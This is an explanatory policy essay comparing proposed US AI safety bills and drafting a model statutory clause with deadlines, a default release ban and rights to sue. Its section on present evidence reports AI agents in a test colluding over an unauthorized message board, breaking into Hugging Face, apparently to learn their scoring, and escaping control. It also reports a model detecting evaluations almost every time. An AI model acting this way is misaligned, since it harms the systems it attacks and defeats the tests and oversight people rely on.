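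A risk can be foreseeable before anyone has suffered harm, so this definition is roughly as precautionary as the phrase "may reasonably be anticipated" in the Clean Air Act, though "material" presumably excludes very small risks. The Clean Air Act's phrase triggers a duty to regulate, while the FRONTIER Act's definition mostly describes what companies have to plan for. The bill does not require any official to decide whether a particular model presents a catastrophic risk.

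It orders officials to write rules. Within 180 days, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "shall" set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, establish a licensing system for independent verifiers, and define which changes to a model or framework are big enough to require new disclosures. If the Under Secretary missed the deadline, a plaintiff with standing could sue under section 706(1) of the APA.

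The effect of missing the deadline would depend on which rule was late. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework within a year of enactment, even if the government had not yet issued its minimum requirements. If those requirements were late, each company would choose its own risk thresholds.

The verification duty, by contrast, depends on the Under Secretary acting first. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier within a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one. If nobody gets a license, the duty never begins, so an official who wanted to spare the companies could do so by delaying the first license.

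Such an official would also have a good scientific excuse. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant's plan is adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation that makes a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Suppose a model will probably bring benefits worth $100 billion and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1 percent, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 20 percent the expected loss is $200 billion and it fails. The Under Secretary could truthfully say that nobody has a reliable way to tell 1 percent from 20 percent for an event that has never happened.

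The bill therefore defines risk in a precautionary way, but its test of acceptability could lead the agency to plead profound uncertainty. Weighing benefits against risks is reasonable, since a model that helps cure diseases may be worth some risk. However, the verifiers' licenses depend on this weighing, so doubt about the result could delay the system for gathering better evidence.

Another provision lets the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, the computing threshold for frontier models, which is now 10²⁶ operations. It also instructs the Under Secretary to set the threshold to cover models that present catastrophic risk. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing than the threshold, the Under Secretary could not extend the Act to them.

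### Emergency orders and the states

The strongest power in the FRONTIER Act is the emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce "may" suspend or restrict a model, including a company's internal use of it, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The process would run as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice first and a chance to fix the problem.
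2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order lapses after 45 days unless a pending hearing shifts the date or a final order replaces it.
3. The Secretary may then issue a final order for 90 days and may renew it on a fresh finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., which applies arbitrary-and-capricious review.

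Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day for each violation. Because the first step needs only a preliminary determination, a willing Secretary could act while the evidence was still incomplete.

The bill would put very little pressure on an unwilling Secretary to act. A licensed verifier must tell the Secretary within 72 hours if it concludes that a model from one of the largest developers poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but the Secretary does not have to reply. A developer can challenge an order in court, but the bill gives nobody a way to challenge a refusal to issue one. A court would probably presume the refusal unreviewable, as the Supreme Court did with the FDA's refusal in *Heckler v. Chaney*.

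The Secretary's inaction would also keep the rest of the federal government from acting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that this power would be the exclusive means by which any federal actor could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's text expressly applies this limit to the President. There is a case for exclusivity, since a company could otherwise face different demands from several agencies at once. But the Secretary should then have a duty to respond to people who ask for the power to be used.

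The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. The word "new" leaves room to argue that existing state laws would survive. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that similar language in an earlier draft could displace all three state frontier laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but worse than nothing as written, because it overrode so much state law.

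The bill sets no later date for pre-emption, so states could lose power on the day of enactment, while developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and might face no deadline for hiring a verifier. Congress could fix this with one sentence keeping state laws in force until the federal rules take effect. A rival outline from three House members would keep state laws in force permanently. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes their proposed SAFE AI Act as a floor that states could build on, with civil penalties and a targeted emergency power. The members have not yet published the bill.

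### Testing and pausing

Hawley's bill is mainly a way to produce evidence. The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days to set up the program and 360 days to recommend permanent rules to Congress. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. No one could release an advanced model without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

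However, a developer would not have to pass the tests. It could take part, get a report of alarming behavior, and lawfully release the model the next day.

It is also unclear what would happen if the Secretary never set up the program. Read literally, the bill might forbid every release, because a company can't take part in a program that doesn't exist. A judge might instead excuse the companies, since the failure would be the government's. Congress should say which result it wants, because the Secretary would be under strong pressure to set up the program if releases were forbidden and under none if companies were excused.

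The Sanders and Casar bill would clearly pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was "up and running" with rules and a process for reviewing models. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, justifies the pause by citing recent cases of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems and AI companies' past promises to stop if their technology outran their safeguards.

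Delay would therefore hurt AI companies, so they would want the regulator to work quickly. But a regulator hostile to AI could prolong the pause by never finishing its rules, and the summary gives no deadline for them. The separate ban on superintelligence is permanent and covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, a description that a court might apply to models already on sale.

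### The land ban of 1984

Congress has used a statutory default of this kind before. In the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984, it banned companies from putting untreated hazardous waste in landfills and other land sites, starting on a series of fixed dates. The ban applied first to solvents and dioxins, in November 1986, and finally to the last third of the listed wastes, on May 8, 1990.

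If the EPA set a treatment standard for a given waste, waste that met the standard could still go into the ground despite the ban. A company could also seek an exemption, but uncertainty counted against the company because it had to show, "to a reasonable degree of certainty", that nothing harmful would leak from its site for as long as the waste stayed dangerous.

People called these provisions "hammers". If the EPA missed its dates for the first two thirds of the listed wastes, a "soft hammer" let companies keep using landfills for a while, provided the sites met certain technical requirements and the company certified that it had no practical alternative. If the EPA missed the last date, a "hard hammer" imposed a total ban. The EPA left a number of the earlier wastes to the soft hammer, but it issued its last large set of standards on May 8, 1990, the day the hard hammer was due to take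 effect. This is consistent with the harsher consequence having made the difference, though one episode can't prove it.

A default like this takes effect without a court order because it applies directly to companies. Nobody has to establish standing, persuade a court that the delay is unreasonable, and then wait for a new deadline. A waste company's lawyers can read the statute and advise the company to stop.

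The default also changes who suffers from delay. When the EPA was late with its lead-dust limits, the delay harmed children. Under the land ban, a late rule threatened businesses that had the staff, data and lobbyists to help the agency finish. If such a business has to sue, it can easily establish standing because the ban costs it money.

The severity of a default is hard to get right. An agency may ignore a mild one, but Congress will probably postpone a ruinous one, as the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI. Congress gave the EPA some relief in advance by allowing extensions of up to two years where the country lacked the capacity to treat a waste.

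### A model clause

A short clause could combine a default with the other tools. This one borrows its definitions of "frontier model" and catastrophic harm from the FRONTIER Act:

> 1. **Trigger.** If a frontier model may reasonably be anticipated to cause or contribute to catastrophic harm, the Secretary shall set conditions on its use and release that address the danger.
> 2. **Deadline.** The Secretary shall decide whether paragraph 1 applies within 90 days after the developer reports that it has finished training the model. The Secretary shall decide again within 90 days after any person petitions with significant new evidence.
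> 3. **Required finding.** The Secretary shall base the decision on the evidence then available and publish the reasons for it. A Secretary who cannot decide shall name the missing fact, explain why the decision depends on it, and give a date for obtaining it.
> 4. **Default.** Until the Secretary finds no danger or sets conditions, the developer shall not release a newly trained model or use it outside a sealed test environment.
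> 5. **Right to sue.** Any State, and any person with a concrete injury, may sue the Secretary to enforce a date or a developer to enforce paragraph 4. A court may also review the reasoning behind the Secretary's finding.

The trigger requires the government to act if danger from a particular model is foreseeable, whereas the FRONTIER Act has no model-specific test that obliges the government to act. Because foreseeable danger is the only test, the Secretary doesn't have to put a price on benefits first, but can consider them later when choosing the conditions.

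The deadline removes the excuse of a heavy workload, which the court accepted from the EPA in the coal mine case. It runs from the end of training, because a company can use a model internally long before selling it.

The required finding settles whether an agency has to make the judgment at all, which two judges disagreed about in the aircraft cases. It also makes the test for profound uncertainty part of the statute. A Secretary who is unable to judge may say so, but has to give specifics.

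Under the default, a new model stays in the laboratory if the Secretary doesn't know whether it is safe, whereas most American statutes leave a product on the market when the agency is uncertain. The default does not apply to models already in use, because otherwise anyone could threaten to shut down a popular product by filing a petition and hoping that the Secretary missed the deadline.

The right to sue is mainly for cases the default does not resolve, such as a late answer to a petition, a developer that ignores the default, or a finding without real reasons. The clause names the states because they may establish standing more easily than a worried individual would.

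The clause forces the Secretary to make a decision and give reasons, but it can't guarantee that they will be good. A Secretary who wants to help the industry can publish a finding of no danger on the first day, with a few pages of reasons, and a court would review it deferentially.

### Whether present evidence would meet the trigger

A Secretary applying this clause in December 2026 would start with the attack in July, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, described the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly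 to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims Anthropic did not intend. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

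The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96 percent of cases the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

A Secretary who didn't want to decide could use these findings to make a serious argument for profound uncertainty. The missing fact is how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If it suspects one almost every time, its good behavior in the laboratory is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. This gap is specific, and it affects the tests a regulator would use. The Secretary could compare it to the EPA's lack of a good way to measure acid deposits.

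The Secretary could add that the break-in caused nothing close to 50 deaths, that it happened in a test designed to provoke hacking, and that the agents were apparently looking for information about their scores. One such incident doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is.

The opposite argument begins with the wording of the trigger, which depends on whether someone could reasonably anticipate a catastrophe, not on how likely one is. In July, models acting without meaningful human oversight attacked a real company's computers and escaped their developer's control, two of the kinds of conduct in the FRONTIER Act's definition. Only the scale of the damage fell short of that definition. The *Ethyl* decision allowed the EPA to draw conclusions from trends and imperfect data, and a larger attack by more capable agents is a fairly modest conclusion.

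If models behave well only when they suspect a test, reassuring results are weaker evidence of safety, but alarming results keep their value as evidence of danger. Judge Chen reasoned similarly about fluoride when he treated doubt about low doses as a reason for a wider safety margin.

METR's review would make it harder for a Secretary to claim that no judgment is possible. METR had less information and less power than a government would have, but it still gave a best guess and explained its basis.

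Only residual doubt remains about the danger of large cyberattacks. The evidence is enough for an agency to give a reasoned answer on whether the danger exists, and under current law a court would probably uphold either answer if the reasons were good. A finding of no danger would be harder to defend for OpenAI's agents than for the Anthropic models METR reviewed. Even for the Anthropic models, the finding would cover only current capabilities, so an agency could infer little from it about the next model.

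The claim of profound uncertainty is stronger on two other questions, because nobody can reliably state how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe or what level of safeguards makes its benefits outweigh that risk. The FRONTIER Act requires answers to both before it allows anyone to verify.

### How much evidence to demand

Researchers disagree about how much evidence governments should want before they regulate AI. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. They point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They think AI regulation should first aim to make the risks easier to find and study, and they list 15 goals that would help.

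In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues are more sympathetic to the idea that policy should follow the science, but they also want policy to produce evidence. They recommend encouraging companies to test models before release, requiring more disclosure, and protecting outside researchers who look in good faith for flaws.

The two groups' practical proposals overlap a great deal, and both groups would welcome the testing in Hawley's bill. They differ more in emphasis. Casper and his colleagues worry more that waiting for evidence becomes a way of never acting.

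The history of other hazards supports that worry, but it doesn't show that governments should skip the research. Plaintiffs can later use the evidence, as they used OSHA's own estimate of deaths in the chromium case. But a research program that isn't tied to a decision can go on for years without leading to one, as happened with acid rain. Hawley's bill has the same gap, because its 360-day report goes to Congress, which has no duty to act on it.

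Gathering evidence before regulating is sensible if the law sets a deadline. The model clause requires the Secretary to decide within 90 days, based on whatever the tests have shown by then. It also requires the developer to withhold the AI model in the meantime, which gives the company a reason to produce the evidence quickly. A law that requires only research gives a company less reason to hurry and may give it a reason to delay.

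### What the deadlines mean at the present pace

Deadlines that are short for chemical regulation may be long for AI. METR estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that models' "time horizon" is doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks METR uses mostly involve software.

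The number of doublings in a period is its length in months divided by 3.6, and each doubling multiplies the time horizon by two:

| Period | Months | Doublings | Time horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days, the date in Hawley's bill and the model clause | 3.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 180 days, the FRONTIER Act's date for rules | 5.9 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| About 18 months, until the FRONTIER Act's verification duty takes full effect | 18 | 5 | 32 |
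| April 2007 ruling to December 2009 endangerment finding | 32 | 8.9 | About 470 |

The third row assumes that the Under Secretary issues the rules on the last permitted day and immediately licenses the first verifier. It also assumes that the largest developers then take the full year allowed to hire one.

This calculation is not a forecast, since the trend may slow down or speed up. A model that can do tasks 32 times as long is also not 32 times as dangerous. METR warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

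Even so, a deadline that runs from enactment is a poor fit for models that improve this quickly. The best public models reach about 27 hours on METR's harder tasks. After 180 days at the same pace, the figure would be about 84 hours, so an agency that spent the whole period writing rules for today's models would by then face different ones. A deadline that restarts with each new model avoids this problem and lets the Secretary answer a narrower question, about one model that already exists.

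A delay like the EPA's after 2007 would defeat the purpose of almost any statute about AI. The EPA could take 32 months over greenhouse gases partly because carbon dioxide did not change in that time.

### Objections

Some experts think it is too early for binding requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing another proposed federal framework, objected that the framework's most important requirements rely on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist", including the methods for evaluating severe risks. If a law requires a test that nobody knows how to run, the result will be a bad test or an indefinite delay.

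That is a good objection to the FRONTIER Act's licensing system, but it is weaker against a duty to judge. METR gave its best guess without a standard test. The Secretary could set modest conditions at first, such as keeping a model off the open internet during trials, and change them as the methods improve. The law should explicitly allow the Secretary to loosen these conditions, unlike drinking-water limits. Some early conditions will still be wrong, and companies will bear their cost.

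A second worry is that judges know nothing about machine learning, but they would need little such knowledge to apply the model clause. They would check whether 90 days have passed and review the Secretary's reasons, as they already review agencies' reasoning about toxicology and climate models. The fluoride case shows the risk of going further and letting a trial judge weigh the science afresh. The drawback of the more modest role is that judges may defer to a poor finding because they can't tell that it is poor.

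Secret evidence is harder to deal with. Much of the important evidence is in company files, and publishing it could reveal trade secrets or help someone build a weapon. The FRONTIER Act lets developers redact their public reports and exempts the verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests, so someone who sues over a finding of no danger might never see the best evidence against it. Anthropic withheld some examples from its public risk report, and METR, which saw them, concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

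METR's review also suggests a partial answer, because METR saw the private material and published its conclusions. Congress could require an outside evaluator's conclusion to appear beside the Secretary's reasons. Judges can read the full record under seal, but a plaintiff would still have to argue without seeing some of the evidence.

The most serious objection is that the President may not want the law to work. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as opposed to regulating AI. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that he dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" that month, then signed a voluntary accord on model safety with AI executives on September 29.

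Even a statutory default needs somebody to enforce it. Congress barred app stores from distributing TikTok starting January 19, 2025, unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law two days before that date. Apple and Google removed the app on time without a court ordering them to. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce the ban, and the companies restored the app in February after the Attorney General assured them they would face no penalty.

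The last paragraph of the model clause addresses that problem by letting states and injured people enforce the default against developers directly. A company might ignore a law that only a friendly Justice Department could enforce, but would be more careful if 50 states could also sue. The FRONTIER Act already lets state attorneys general sue developers over reporting and verification, but only the federal government could enforce an emergency order. Congress would have to let others enforce those orders too, and some judges may doubt that anyone outside the federal government should enforce federal law against private companies.

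The President can veto a bill containing a clause like this one, however it is drafted, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of each house. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. The clause would need a President willing to sign it, or much wider support than any of these bills has shown. The SAFE AI Act may be the easiest place to propose it, since its sponsors are still asking experts for suggestions on the text.
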